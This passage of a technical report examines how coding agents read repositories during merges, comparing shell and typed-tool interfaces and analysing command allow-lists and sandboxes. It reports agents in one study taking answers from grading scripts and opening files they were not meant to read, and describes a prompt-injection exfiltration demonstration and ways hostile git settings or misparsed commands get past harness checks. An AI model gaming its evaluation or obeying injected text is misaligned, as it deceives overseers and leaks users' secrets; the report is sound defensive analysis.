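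The third premise, that an agent handling a large merge needs to batch its reads and filter the results, therefore holds up reasonably well. The fourth premise, that only a general shell can provide this, does not follow. Three controlled studies offer evidence on whether agents still do better with a shell in practice.

### Typed tools against bash at Microsoft

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared five interfaces on two benchmarks of office work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The study used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company where agents write code, handle files and message simulated colleagues. The other benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, most of which ask for a written answer based on shared files.

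In the two simplest setups, the agent had either a catalogue of typed tools, which are functions with fixed parameters, or the bash shell. A third setup offered both. A fourth offered bash and a folder where the agent could save tools it had written for later tasks. The fifth used programmatic tool calling, in which the agent wrote programs that could act only through the typed tools. The table gives the average score, with the tokens used per task in brackets.

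| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% (945k) | 45.3% (465k) | 41.1% (397k) | 39.8% (328k) |
| Typed tools and bash | 67.2% (569k) | 66.3% (508k) | 47.2% (396k) | 45.5% (257k) |
| Bash | 69.4% (264k) | 67.1% (377k) | 48.5% (215k) | 44.6% (176k) |
| Bash with saved tools | 67.1% (249k) | 66.4% (436k) | 46.9% (237k) | 45.9% (228k) |
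| Programs over typed tools | 52.9% (406k) | 45.1% (242k) | 40.1% (337k) | 37.8% (256k) |

Bash alone scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher than typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents, while using 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Adding typed tools to bash did not detectably change the scores.

In the bash-only setup on TheAgentCompany, 94.3% of the agents' calls were composed, a broad category that includes any call that runs over several lines. The median call contained four commands. Loops were much less common. Control-flow words appeared in 27.5% of calls, and that figure also counts `if` and `case` statements and loops inside embedded Python code. On APEX-Agents, 96.5% of calls were composed and 67.8% contained control-flow words, mostly in embedded programs. These figures measure how models use a shell when they have one, not how much of that use the tasks required.

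The restricted programs are a better test because they could loop, chain calls and filter results without a shell. They used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than direct calls to the same typed tools, so composition saved money, but it had little effect on scores. Across both models, the programs scored 3.5 points higher than direct calls on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents, where the difference was within the margin of error. Bash outscored the programs by 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points on APEX-Agents.

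Something other than composition must explain most of bash's lead. One likely cause is that none of the 60 tools in the catalogue for TheAgentCompany could run a program from the workspace or compare two versions of a file. Bash's lead was largest in software engineering, where an agent that can't run the code it has just written is at a disadvantage even if it can use loops. The restricted programs' calls also failed more often. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of them succeeded, compared with 92.1% of calls in the bash-only setup. Models may have had more practice with bash.

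This makes the study weak evidence about reading a repository. The reading commands an agent needs for a merge fit in a short list, so a catalogue could cover them much more completely than 60 tools can cover a whole company's work. None of the tasks was described as a merge, and agents also used the shells to create files, contact services and run code, so the scores reflect much more than the ability to read.

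The shell also let agents read things they were not supposed to. During development, some took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or opened the simulated colleagues' files instead of asking the colleagues. Mak et al. blocked both shortcuts before the runs they report.

### Same abilities, different tools

If missing abilities explain much of Microsoft's result, the gap should shrink when every interface can do the same things. Xu and colleagues tested this on coding tasks. Three models each tried to fix 65 reported bugs, with ten attempts per bug in each of six setups, or 11,700 runs in total. The baseline setup had only bash, and another added four simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files. A third replaced bash with Python, and the others added a natural-language search tool or a tool for taking notes.

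Each model solved a similar share of the bugs under all six setups, but the simple tools made results more consistent. One measure of consistency was the estimated chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed. Adding the simple tools to bash raised that chance from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, from 26.6% to 28.0% for Kimi K2.5, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Fewer shell mistakes probably explain part of the improvement. Qwen's malformed commands fell from 0.96 per run to 0.01, and its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19. The other two models rarely made these mistakes in the first place, which fits their smaller gains.

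With the simple tools, those stronger models also split up work they had combined in bash. Kimi took 5% more steps and Sonnet 8% more, and both used 20% more input tokens. Python had the opposite effect, cutting the average number of steps from 77 to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Sonnet. On these tasks, combining operations more easily made the agents faster and cheaper to run, but not noticeably better at fixing bugs.

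The interface also affected what the agents read. The natural-language search tool passed each question to a second copy of the model, which ran ordinary shell searches. With this tool, Sonnet read 64.3% of the files that the researchers classed as highly relevant, up from 57.8% with bash alone. It also read more files that were irrelevant, and the relevant share of the files it read fell from 91.9% to 81.6%.

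The study can't show what happens when an agent has only read tools instead of a shell, because the setup with simple tools kept bash and the Python setup could run arbitrary code. The tasks also used little git, which accounted for only 2% to 3% of the operations in the bash-only runs. An agent resolving a merge would use it far more.

### Where the savings come from

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. In one arm, each agent had its normal tools. In another, it had a shell and some reading tools but no dedicated editing tools. In the third, it had only one tool, which ran Python and shell code. Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 bug fixes, three times per arm.

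Pass rates with the code tool were within 3 points of those in the cheaper of the other two arms, but costs varied more. The code tool was 24.6% cheaper for Claude on the computing tasks and 19.9% cheaper for Codex on the bug fixes. It was 6.7% cheaper for Codex on the computing tasks and 14.4% more expensive for Claude on the bug fixes, but chance could explain both differences.

Codex's saving on the bug fixes came largely from shorter tool output. It made about 18 requests to the model per run with either its normal tools or the code tool. In one example, it looked up three things in a single turn both ways, using parallel shell calls with the normal tools and one script with the code tool. The typical output was also about the same length, but the 99th percentile fell from the 40,154-character limit with the normal tools to 16,736 characters with the code tool. On one bug in the Django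 web framework, a broad keyword search with the normal tools hit the limit, while a narrower search with the code tool returned 1,514 characters.

This fits the token arithmetic for the merge, in which parallel calls take the same number of round trips as a loop and filtering saves more. But having a shell was not enough to make the agent filter well. Codex could use pipes in the shell arm too, and that arm cost 4.8% more than the normal tools on the bug fixes.

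All three arms could run any code, so this study doesn't test a read-only interface either. For Codex, the restrictions were only instructions in the prompt, although recorded use of the forbidden editing tool was under 1%. To stop agents from looking up the correct fix, the researchers deleted each repository's history before every bug-fixing run, which left one commit and no second branch to read.

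## What "read-only" means and what read access can expose

The case for a tighter allow-list starts from the premise that every added command gives injected text more ways to cause harm. That is harder to believe of commands that only read. Someone who lets an agent run `git log` without asking usually assumes that looking at a repository can't do any damage. But people use "read-only" to mean at least three things:

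- The command changes no file.
- The command starts no program that nobody approved.
- The command discloses nothing to anyone who shouldn't have it.

A command can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as four ordinary cases show.

| Command | Changes a file? | Starts another program? | Discloses anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A status command that refreshes git's index | Yes, but only cached details | Only if a setting names one | File names |
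| A diff with an option to save its output | Yes, whichever file the caller names | Only if a setting names one | Not by itself |
| A diff that git produces through a helper program | Depends on the helper | Yes | Depends on the helper |
| A search that reaches a credential file outside the project | No | No | Yes |

### Reading commands that write

`git status` writes to disk, although it is on almost everybody's list of harmless commands. Git's index stores details about each file, such as its size and when it last changed, so that git can detect edits without reading every file. According to Git's manual, `git status` updates these details and writes the index back by default. The write only saves later commands some work, and git has an option to skip it. But git locks the index while writing, and another git process that needs the lock at that moment may fail. An agent that checks the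 status in the background could therefore cause a user's commit to fail.

Hardly anyone would want an approval request each time a reading command updates a cache, so a workable rule is to allow those updates but not changes to source files, settings or recorded history. Someone then has to decide what counts as a cache. For example, git can store a file converter's output in the repository to avoid running the converter again. In a partial clone, which leaves some objects on the server, printing an old version of a file can make git download the missing object and keep it.

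Saving a diff is more serious. Git's diff command has an option that sends its output to a file instead of the screen. Much of that output consists of lines from the versions being compared, so whoever wrote the incoming branch partly controls the file's contents. If another program later runs that file or loads it as settings, the write becomes a way to start a program. A rule that allows the diff command by name also allows this option. Other standard commands pose similar risks. Anthropic lists those for finding files and sorting text among the commands with options that can write files or run programs.

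### How a git read starts another program

A helper program is one that git starts because a setting, an attribute or an environment variable names it. Most helpers have a legitimate use. For example, git can't usefully compare two photographs line by line, so a developer might configure it to run a program that lists each photograph's camera settings as text, and to compare those lists instead.

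This takes two settings, and Git's manual describes both on its page about attributes. A `.gitattributes` file in the project assigns all the photographs to a named driver. Git's configuration, which is not part of the project's commits, specifies the program that the driver runs. A plain `git diff` on a photograph then starts that program. So do `git show` and `git log` when they print changes, because Git runs text converters by default for all three commands. Another kind of helper replaces Git's own comparison. `git diff` also runs these helpers by default, but `git log` needs an explicit option. Even `git status` can start a program, if a setting names one to report which files have changed.

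In a Git mailing list discussion of Git's security boundary, a contributor called running external code "a key extensibility feature" and noted that many settings specify commands to run. That is fine as long as the person running Git also chose the settings.

Suppose one of the web shop's developers clones the repository from the company's server and runs `git log -p`. Cloning copies the commits but not the configuration or the hooks (programs that git runs at fixed points in its work), so git uses the developer's own settings. If a contractor instead sends the project as a zip file that includes the `.git` folder, and the developer unpacks it and runs the same command, git uses the contractor's configuration. Even if the commits and files are identical, that configuration may name a program to run. A checker that looks only at the command line can't distinguish the two cases.

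Git's manual makes the same distinction. It is generally safe to clone a repository with untrusted content and inspect it with `git log`, but not to run git commands in a `.git` folder that came from an untrusted source. By default, git refuses to run in a repository that belongs to another user. That doesn't help with the zip file, because the unpacked files belong to whoever unpacked them. For a repository from an untrusted source, the manual recommends first making a fresh clone, which leaves the settings behind, but warns that cloning also carries some risk.

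This problem also affects people who don't use an agent. On the Git mailing list (2025), Michael Lohmann complained that someone can download a folder without realising it is a repository, and that running `git status` there may execute a stranger's code. Some command-line prompts run `git status` automatically.

Hostile settings can also come from outside the project folder. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes a vulnerability affecting computers that several people share. An attacker could place a `.git` folder in a shared location above the victim's working folder, and git would load its settings, including ones that run commands. Git's developers released new versions to address this.

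Malicious git settings can also arrive through a clone, if an attacker hides a second repository inside the first. A bare repository is a git store without a working tree. Its contents, including its settings, are ordinary files, so an attacker can commit them to a subfolder of another project. Git has a setting that protects against this by ignoring any bare repository the user hasn't named explicitly. An untrusted repository can't turn this protection off, because git accepts the setting only from configuration the repository doesn't control.

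### Joshi's four conditions

These cases explain the rule that Joshi proposes for harnesses. A version-control command such as status or log counts as read-only only if it meets four conditions:

1. No global option points git at a different folder or a different configuration.
2. The command line doesn't also change directory.
3. The command line doesn't first create the files of a git store.
4. Neither the current folder nor any folder above it holds the files of a bare repository, or a link to a store that nobody has verified.

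All four ensure that the harness can identify which settings git is about to load. For instance, if a command line changes directory before it calls git, the harness may have checked one repository while git opens another. Claude Code similarly asks before running git after changing to a different directory, because that directory's hooks could run.

The drawback is more approval requests. An agent that moves into a subfolder and checks the status in one line will trigger a request, even if the user wrote the whole project. Joshi's proposed test checks for both missing and unnecessary requests. The builder sets up a trap folder containing the files of a bare repository and confirms that the harness asks for approval there, then confirms that a status command in a normal repository still runs without approval.

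As worded, the conditions would still let through the contractor's zip file, because an unpacked repository looks like any other. Joshi has a separate rule that nothing declared in a folder's files may run until the person trusts the folder, but wrote it for the harness's own extensions, such as hooks and tool servers. The conditions also don't cover options that save output to a file, so a harness needs another check for those.

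In a typical merge, if the developer cloned the repository normally and wrote the configuration, the reading commands start only helpers the developer chose. The incoming branch can change `.gitattributes` to send its own files to a converter that is already set up, but it can't name a new program. That leaves an attacker fairly few options, such as exploiting a bug in how the converter handles a malformed image. The agent's editing tool may be the bigger risk. If injected text can get the agent to change git's settings, a later read will run whatever program they name. Claude Code lists `.git` as a protected path for this tool, and a harness without such a rule can't safely treat any git command as read-only.

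### Where the contents go

When a coding agent reads a file, the contents go into the model's prompt, which is sent to the model provider's servers. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) contrasts this with a compiler, the program that turns source code into something the computer can run. What the compiler reads ends up in compiled code on the same machine.

This is acceptable for most companies because their contract with the provider allows it, but it isn't acceptable for everyone. Roy's research group at the University of Iowa works on software that simulates fluid flow. Parts of such software may contain unpublished research, or methods licensed from another party on terms that forbid sharing them. An agent that opens those files has disclosed them, even if it works perfectly and nobody has attacked it.

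Whether a read discloses too much therefore depends on who may see the file, and the command text doesn't contain that information. A search for `timeout` is harmless in the web shop's folder, but from the developer's home folder it might print a line from a file of cloud credentials, without changing anything or starting another program.

Joshi divides secrets into two groups. The first, which Joshi would hide from every tool, are kept in fixed places outside any project, and include remote-login keys, cloud logins and package-publishing tokens. The second are ordinary project files whose names suggest a secret, such as an environment file in the project folder, but which the tests may need. Hiding these files stops some normal work, but if the harness leaves them readable, an agent that follows injected text can read them.

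Rules about particular files also have gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rules against reading a file do not apply when a shell command searches a whole folder without naming the file, and only the sandbox stops every process from reaching it. Some secrets are not in files. Programs often receive access tokens as environment variables, which some commands for listing running programs can display. Claude Code asks before running those commands in a form that displays the variables.

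### Secrets in old commits

Git's object database holds the complete history of a project, so a deleted secret is usually still there. Suppose a developer of the web shop commits `settings.py` with a live payment key on Monday and removes the key on Tuesday. A search of the working tree no longer finds the key. But Monday's version of the file is still in the database, and `git log -p -- settings.py` prints the key twice, once as a line added on Monday and once as a line removed on Tuesday.

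An agent resolving a conflict in `settings.py` has a good reason to run that command, because it shows why each side changed the file. The agent also gets a key it wasn't looking for. A rule against opening `settings.py` on disk wouldn't prevent this, since git reads the old version from its own store.

This makes it harder to limit what the agent can read. The merge agent found the explanation for the deleted `payments/retry.py` in the repository's history, which also contains old keys. A harness could hide the history of certain paths, but somebody would have to know which paths once held a secret. Revoking the key is safer, because every full clone made since Monday has a copy of it.

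### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The disclosures described so far are accidental, but an attacker who can write to a branch can try to cause one deliberately by planting instructions in the branch's files, its commit messages or even its name, which git prints in conflict markers. An agent that merges someone's work has to read text that person wrote.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The risk arises because "LLMs follow instructions in content" and can't reliably tell who wrote them. An attacker can therefore put a comment in a source file telling the agent to find a key and send it to them.

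Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such an attack. In one case, a single tool server for GitHub provided all three ingredients. It could read public issues, which anybody can write, read private repositories, and open pull requests that others could see. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, links to a later demonstration involving Google's coding tool Antigravity. The firm PromptArmor put tiny text on a web page that looked like an integration guide. Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

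In June 2025, Willison thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey such text. That looks too pessimistic for the best-protected agents in the Trajectory Labs test, but his advice to avoid the combination doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists.

A read-only rule removes very little of the combination. It leaves the private data in place because it permits reading, and it leaves the untrusted text because the merge requires it. It can remove part of the outward channel by stopping shell commands that upload files or contact a web address. Even that works only if the reading commands don't start any unapproved programs, since a helper program can open its own connection.

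The agent may also have channels outside the shell, such as a browser, a web-fetching tool, or a link in its reply that the user might click. For a merge agent, the merge itself is another channel. If the project is public and injected text causes the agent to copy a key into a merged file, publishing the commit exposes the key.

A few reads themselves send information out. According to Anthropic, opening a file on a network share from Windows can send the user's login credentials to the computer named in the path. Claude Code asks the user before running a read command on a network path.

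According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of the published attacks quickly, usually by closing the outward channel. That channel is also the easiest of the three to remove from a merge agent, because resolving a conflict rarely needs the network once the repository is on disk. Injected text could still cause the agent to resolve a conflict badly, but the agent would have far fewer ways to pass on what it reads.

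### Fifteen ways to reach one protected file

Roy's study tested how well the usual protections can keep an agent away from a particular file. The group wanted the compiler, but not the agent, to be able to read certain source files. They couldn't remove the files because the program doesn't build without them.

Four protections were meant to keep the agent, Claude Code, from reading protected files. The agent ran in a container, which limited it to certain folders. The harness had permission rules that blocked particular commands and paths, and a sandbox that also blocked paths. An instruction file listed, in plain language, what the agent should not read. Roy listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the model and worked out which protections would stop each one.

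| Protection | Routes covered, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Instruction file | 0 |
| Container | 0 |
| Permission rules | 3 |
| Sandbox | 9 |
| Permission rules and sandbox together | 10 |

The container protected none of the restricted files because they were inside the project folder, which the agent needed. The instruction file stated the rule exactly but did not enforce it.

Only two routes were blocked by both the permission rules and the sandbox. The sandbox blocked seven more that got past the rules, because the rules compare the text of a command with a list, and there are many ways to read a file without writing a listed command next to the protected path. The rules blocked one route that the sandbox didn't, the harness's own file reader, which runs outside the sandbox.

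Neither protection covered the remaining five. In each, the agent gets the file through a program the rules already allow. One example is the project's git history. The protected files were under version control, and an old version has no path of its own that a rule could list. Another is the compiler, which must be able to read the files and can do more than compile them.

Roy tested only two of the fifteen routes, using decoy files, and the harness refused both. The table of results has 60 cells, one for each combination of route and protection. Nine come straight from the rules or the vendor's documentation, 21 come from Roy's own reasoning, and the other 30 are the two columns of zeros. Nobody else checked the classification. Each route also stands for a class of commands, so 10 out of 15 does not mean that the set-up would stop two thirds of attacks. Still, the study shows convincingly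 that the two protections have different gaps, and that neither can take account of which program is doing the reading. Roy points out that GitHub and Cursor acknowledge similar limits for their own coding agents.

Roy's group revised its list of forbidden commands four times in five weeks while protecting the same two paths. The list grew from 14 rules to 586, and from 10 command names to 145. The last revision added 30 rules but no new names, closing a gap in which 15 commands were forbidden for the protected folder but not for the protected file. After that revision, five of the fifteen routes were still open.

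Over seven weeks of ordinary work, the harness refused 64 commands. Roy classed only 4 as attempts to reach a protected target, though the sorting method may have missed some. In 54 of the 64 refusals, the agent had joined several commands on one line and only one of them broke a rule, but the harness refused the whole line.

### "The agent can already read everything its user can"

Defenders of broad access can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that restricting which reading commands a coding agent may run achieves nothing. The agent normally runs under its user's account, so it can open any file the user can, as can the user's editor and every script the user starts.

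Joshi rightly concedes that any process outside the sandbox that runs as the same user can read whatever that person can. A tighter command list therefore does little for secrecy on its own. If the list allows even one command that prints any file by path, the agent can already print the credential file, and forbidding a second such command doesn't protect it. Adding a command still matters for the other two senses of read-only, because each command has its own options for writing files and its own ways of starting programs. Disclosure depends much more on which paths the agent can reach and which channels it can send data through than on the length of the list.

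But the reply doesn't show that the reads are harmless. In Roy's set-up, the compiler and the agent run under the same account with the same permissions. The compiler can safely open the protected files at every build because their contents stay on the machine. Unlike an ordinary editor, an agent can send a key file to another company or change its behaviour because of a sentence in the file, so its user may reasonably want it to read less than they do.

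The agent also doesn't have to run with all of its user's access. In an arrangement Roy describes, a second account holds the protected files and builds the program on request, so the agent never has permission to open them. The drawback for Roy's group is that the compiler's error messages quote lines from the files. Passing these messages to the agent reveals some of the contents, but without them the agent can't correct its mistakes.

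Access is easier to limit for a merge. To resolve the web shop's conflicts, the agent read only files and history inside the repository, and it didn't need the developer's login keys or cloud credentials. Blocking its access to the rest of the home folder would have almost no effect on the task. The agent could still read the old payment key, because the key is in the history it needs for the merge.

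## How command allow-lists decide, and what tighter lists cost

An agent resolving a merge conflict needs about half a dozen git commands, plus a few for listing and searching files. For these to run without approval requests, the harness has to recognise them from their text. Stricter rules for doing this usually produce more escalations, which are commands the harness refuses or sends to a person because the rules did not clear them. Looser rules produce more over-allows, which are commands the rules cleared as read-only although they were not.

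### From program names to whole lines

The loosest rule names only a program. In Claude Code's notation, `git *` allows every git command, because the `*` stands for any text. The agent can then read everything in the repository, but it can also commit, push and change git's settings.

An allow-list rule that includes the git subcommand, such as `show` or `push`, allows far less than one that names only `git`. `git show *` allows reading any stored file or commit, but not pushing. It also allows every option of `git show`, including those that write to a file.

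A rule can also list the permitted options. Somebody then has to read the program's manual, decide which options are read-only, and check again for each new version. The harness asks for approval of any option missing from the list, even a harmless one. Listing the forbidden options instead takes less work, but an option that nobody thought of runs without approval.

An exact rule allows a command only if its full text matches. If the rule is `git status`, the harness still asks for approval to run `git status --short`. Exact rules suit commands that the agent repeats word for word, such as the one that runs a project's tests. They are impractical for reading file versions, because the web shop's merge would need 34 separate rules. An allowed command can also have different effects in different repositories. Running `git status` in the repository from the contractor's zip file could start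 a program that the contractor had chosen.

Each of these rules applies to one command, but a shell line can contain several. Many harnesses therefore parse the line into separate commands and allow it only if every command would be allowed on its own.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Over-allows | Unnecessary escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | `git *` | Commits, pushes, changes to settings | Almost none |
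| Program and subcommand | `git show *` | Options that write files or start programs | Few |
| Permitted options | `git show` with listed options | Options that somebody misjudged | Harmless options not on the list |
| Exact command | `git status` | Effects that depend on git's settings | Any other wording |
| Whole line | Every command must pass | Lines that the checker misreads | Harmless lines that it can't parse |

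Allow and deny rules can both fail to match a command that the agent writes in an unusual form. When an allow rule misses a permitted command, the user gets an unnecessary permission request, but when a deny rule misses a forbidden command, the command may run. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

Wildcards are easy to get wrong, even for the people who designed the notation. A sample configuration in an older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* allowed any git command ending in `main`. That rule covered merges and pushes as well as reads, although the sample denied pushes separately. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules that put the wildcard before the subcommand.

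### How Claude Code decides

Claude Code users can write rules that deny a command, ask for approval before it runs, or allow it. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad rule that is checked earlier. If a developer denies `git *` and allows `git show *`, the agent can't use `git show`.

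Many reads need no user rule because Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands. Anthropic lists `ls`, `cat`, `echo`, `pwd`, `head`, `tail`, `grep`, `find`, `wc`, `which`, `diff`, `stat`, `du`, `cd` and the read-only forms of git. Users can't edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it. For some programs, Claude Code also checks the options. It runs an ordinary `find` without asking, but asks first if the command would delete files.

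Claude Code splits a command line at pipes, semicolons, line breaks and other command separators. The line runs without approval only if every part matches an allow rule or belongs to the read-only set. `git status && npm test` therefore needs approval only for `npm test`. If the user approves the line and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone.

Deny and ask rules apply to commands inside a command substitution or loop body as well as those at the top level of a line, so a developer who denies `git push *` also blocks a loop that pushes several branches with that command. If a line sets a variable before running a command, a deny rule still matches the command, but an allow rule matches only if Claude Code considers the variable safe.

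In Manual mode, where a person answers the requests, several reads still prompt although the programs are in the built-in set:

- Git after a change of directory. Claude Code used to ask whenever a line combined `cd` with git. It no longer asks if the `cd` leads back to the current directory.
- Unquoted wildcards with programs such as `git`, `find` and `sort`. The shell replaces a wildcard with matching file names before the program starts, and a file name can look like an option. `wc -l src/*.py` runs without a request, because no option of `wc` writes anything.
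- Lines that Claude Code can't fully parse, and all lines longer than 10,000 characters.
- Commands that set certain special shell variables, such as the one that tells the shell where to look for programs.

These rules all have a reason, but they will sometimes interrupt a user who is doing nothing unusual. An agent might reasonably use `git diff *.py` to see what changed in the Python files, but the user has to approve the command first. Quoting the pattern, so that git does the matching, avoids this check.

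### One loop under three sets of rules

The loop for reading all 34 versions in the web shop's merge was:

```
git ls-files -u | while read mode id stage path; do
    echo "== $path (stage $stage)"
    git cat-file blob "$id"
done
```

Nothing in it changes a source file. Whether Claude Code would run it without asking is hard to tell from the documentation.

The harness splits the line at the pipe. `git ls-files -u` only reads, so it probably counts as one of the read-only forms of git, though Anthropic doesn't list them. `echo` is in the built-in set. `git cat-file` also only reads, but its last argument is a variable whose value comes from the first command's output, so the value isn't available when the harness checks the text. The shell's own `read` command isn't among the programs Anthropic names.

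The larger uncertainty concerns the loop itself. Anthropic states that deny and ask rules apply inside a loop body, but doesn't state whether allow rules and the read-only set do. If they do, the loop may run at once. If they don't, the user gets a request. The variable called `path` could cause one as well. In zsh, the default shell on macOS, that name is tied to the list of places where the shell looks for programs, and Anthropic gives only examples of the special variables that trigger a request. (In zsh the loop would also fail, since overwriting that list stops the shell from finding git.)

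A developer can make sure that the loop needs approval or is blocked by adding an ask or deny rule for `git cat-file *`. To make sure that it runs without a permission request, the developer can either allow every shell command, which gives up the allow-list, or write a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can approve this one. The agent can also avoid the loop by naming the versions in a single `git show` or by sending 34 parallel calls.

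OpenAI's *Rules* describes how Codex compares the start of a command's argument list with a pattern, such as `git` followed by `show`. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, with forbid ahead of ask and ask ahead of allow. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it is a plain chain of commands made up of ordinary words and joined by pipes, semicolons, `&&` or `||`. If the script contains a variable, wildcard, redirection, substitution or loop, Codex treats the whole script as one command that starts with the shell's name. A rule allowing `git cat-file` therefore doesn't match a loop that runs `git cat-file`.

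Codex's matching sounds stricter than Claude Code's, but a failed match has a different consequence. In Codex, an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without asking for approval. A command that matches no rule can still run inside the sandbox, and OpenAI says the default preset runs such commands automatically in the working directory. The loop would normally run there without interrupting the user, and the sandbox would limit what it could do.

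Codex users therefore need allow rules mainly for harmless commands that the sandbox would stop. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes one such rule from the company's own configuration. It lets engineers' agents view and list pull requests on GitHub, which requires network access. A careless allow rule removes both the approval request and the sandbox. Rule writers can attach example commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. This catches rules that are broader or narrower than intended, but only for the cases the writer thought of.

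*FailureMem* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent of the same name that inspects JavaScript projects while fixing visual bugs. Its read-only shell uses a blacklist instead of an allow-list, so it runs any command that isn't forbidden. The blacklist includes commands that delete or move files, git commands that change the repository, network programs and package managers. The shell also blocks output redirection, command substitution, background processes and `cd`. It allows pipes and semicolons but checks the parts. *FailureMem* doesn't mention loops, so the outcome for the 34 versions is unclear here too.

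A blacklist causes few interruptions, but if a project installs a program that nobody listed, the agent can run it. Ma and colleagues call the shell "strictly read-only", but elsewhere they write that the agent can use it to run scripts that reproduce a bug. Those scripts can do anything they are written to do. Text matching can also block harmless commands. FailureMem forbids `git merge`, which may also block `git merge-base`, a command that only finds a common ancestor, depending on how the matching works.

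Adding this shell to a basic version of the agent raised the share of issues it fixed from 28.6% to 30.2%, or about 8 more out of 517. Ma and colleagues did not test an unrestricted shell, so we don't know how many more issues the agent would have fixed without the restrictions.

### Why a checked command can still surprise

All these checkers have the same central weakness. The harness reads the text of a command and, if it classifies the command as safe, passes the text to a shell. The shell separately parses the text to find where each command begins and ends, then starts a program that interprets its own arguments. The decision is sound only if the harness interprets the text the same way the shell and the program do.

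The harness can parse a line as one command when the shell runs it as two. A better parser helps with this, but not when both parse the line the same way and the program then does something with its arguments that the rule's writer didn't foresee. To prevent that, somebody has to know every way each permitted program can write a file or start another program.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) measured this gap in eight coding agents. Li ran each test command through the product's own checker, then executed it in Bash in an isolated container and recorded which programs started and which files changed. Every checker allowed at least one command that had a forbidden effect. Li also counted 58 public advisories about bypassed shell approval for ten mainstream agents between July 2025 and October 2026. Those ten include Claude Code, which was not among the eight tested.

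These results cover two of the three senses of "read-only", those concerning changes to files and unapproved programs. Li did not study disclosure, so letting an agent print a credential file from outside the project would not have counted as a checker error.

### Escalations and over-allows in eight products

A checker that escalated every command would never wrongly allow one, so Li also measured how the products treat ordinary commands. One collection contained 184 commands meant only to read and 316 that did more than read. Li gave the products the same read-only policy, as far as their rule notations could express it. The policy permitted 18 programs for inspecting files, 6 git subcommands and limited forms of two other programs. Differences between the products therefore come much more from how each checker applies a list than from what the list contains.

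| Product | Read-only commands escalated, of 184 | Other commands over-allowed, of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 57 (31.0%) | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 48 (26.1%) | 2 |
| Continue | 30 (16.3%) | 18 |
| Gemini CLI | 7 (3.8%) | 39 |
| OpenCode | 4 (2.2%) | 48 |
| Roo Code | 4 (2.2%) | 12 |
| Qwen Code | 3 (1.6%) | 53 |

The eighth product, Cline, was not comparable with the other seven because Li could test it only with its own standard check. Cline escalated none of the read-only commands and over-allowed 219 of the others.

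Codex and Mistral Vibe are the strict ones. Codex analyses only plain chains of commands, and Mistral Vibe has extra checks for 15 programs, which probably explains some of their escalations. Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Roo Code and Qwen Code rarely interrupted a read but let through between 12 and 53 commands that were not reads. Continue, which relies on a built-in classifier, fits neither group, since it interrupted reads more often than Roo Code and also let through more commands that were not reads.

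How many extra interruptions a stricter allow-list causes depends on the list it replaces. Mistral Vibe had 44 more escalations than Roo Code and 10 fewer over-allows, or 4.4 unnecessary interruptions for each mistake avoided. But Roo Code over-allowed 36 fewer commands than OpenCode while escalating the same number of reads. A product with OpenCode's results could therefore probably become considerably safer without interrupting its users more.

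Li judged 23 of the 184 reads unsuitable for a fair comparison because they were fragments of longer scripts or used options found only on macOS. Codex and Mistral Vibe each escalated 20 of those 23. Of the remaining 161 reads, Codex escalated 23.0% and Mistral Vibe 17.4%.

The mix of commands in a test collection also differs from what agents write. Li replayed 60 recorded runs in which agents had fixed bugs, again with the short read-only list. Codex cleared 342 commands, Gemini CLI 350 and Roo Code 353, even though Codex had escalated fourteen times as many reads as Roo Code in the test collection. Each product made 9 mistakes, of which 5 were harmless side effects, such as git refreshing its index, and 4 were commands that edited a file in place.

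The likely explanation is that all three lacked permission to change directory, which agents do constantly. In 12 of the 60 runs, every command began with `cd`, which was not on the list. For ShellPlan, a stricter checker that Li built, `cd` and a program that numbers lines accounted for 198 of 221 escalated reads. Adding these two harmless commands to a list may therefore prevent more interruptions than loosening how the checker matches every command.

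This is encouraging for a merge agent, whose reads use a small and fairly stable set of commands. A developer could record a few merges, see which harmless commands triggered permission requests, and add those to the list. The list would then have most of the convenience of a loose one without allowing commands it shouldn't.

### Approval fatigue

Unnecessary approval requests take time to answer and add to approval fatigue, which makes people less likely to refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

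Approval requests can also create permanent exceptions, because many of Claude Code's prompts offer to save a rule that lets similar commands run without asking in future. Claude Code shows this option only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow, which protects users who read the prompt. But users who have stopped reading may save broad rules just to stop the requests, gradually loosening a strict list.

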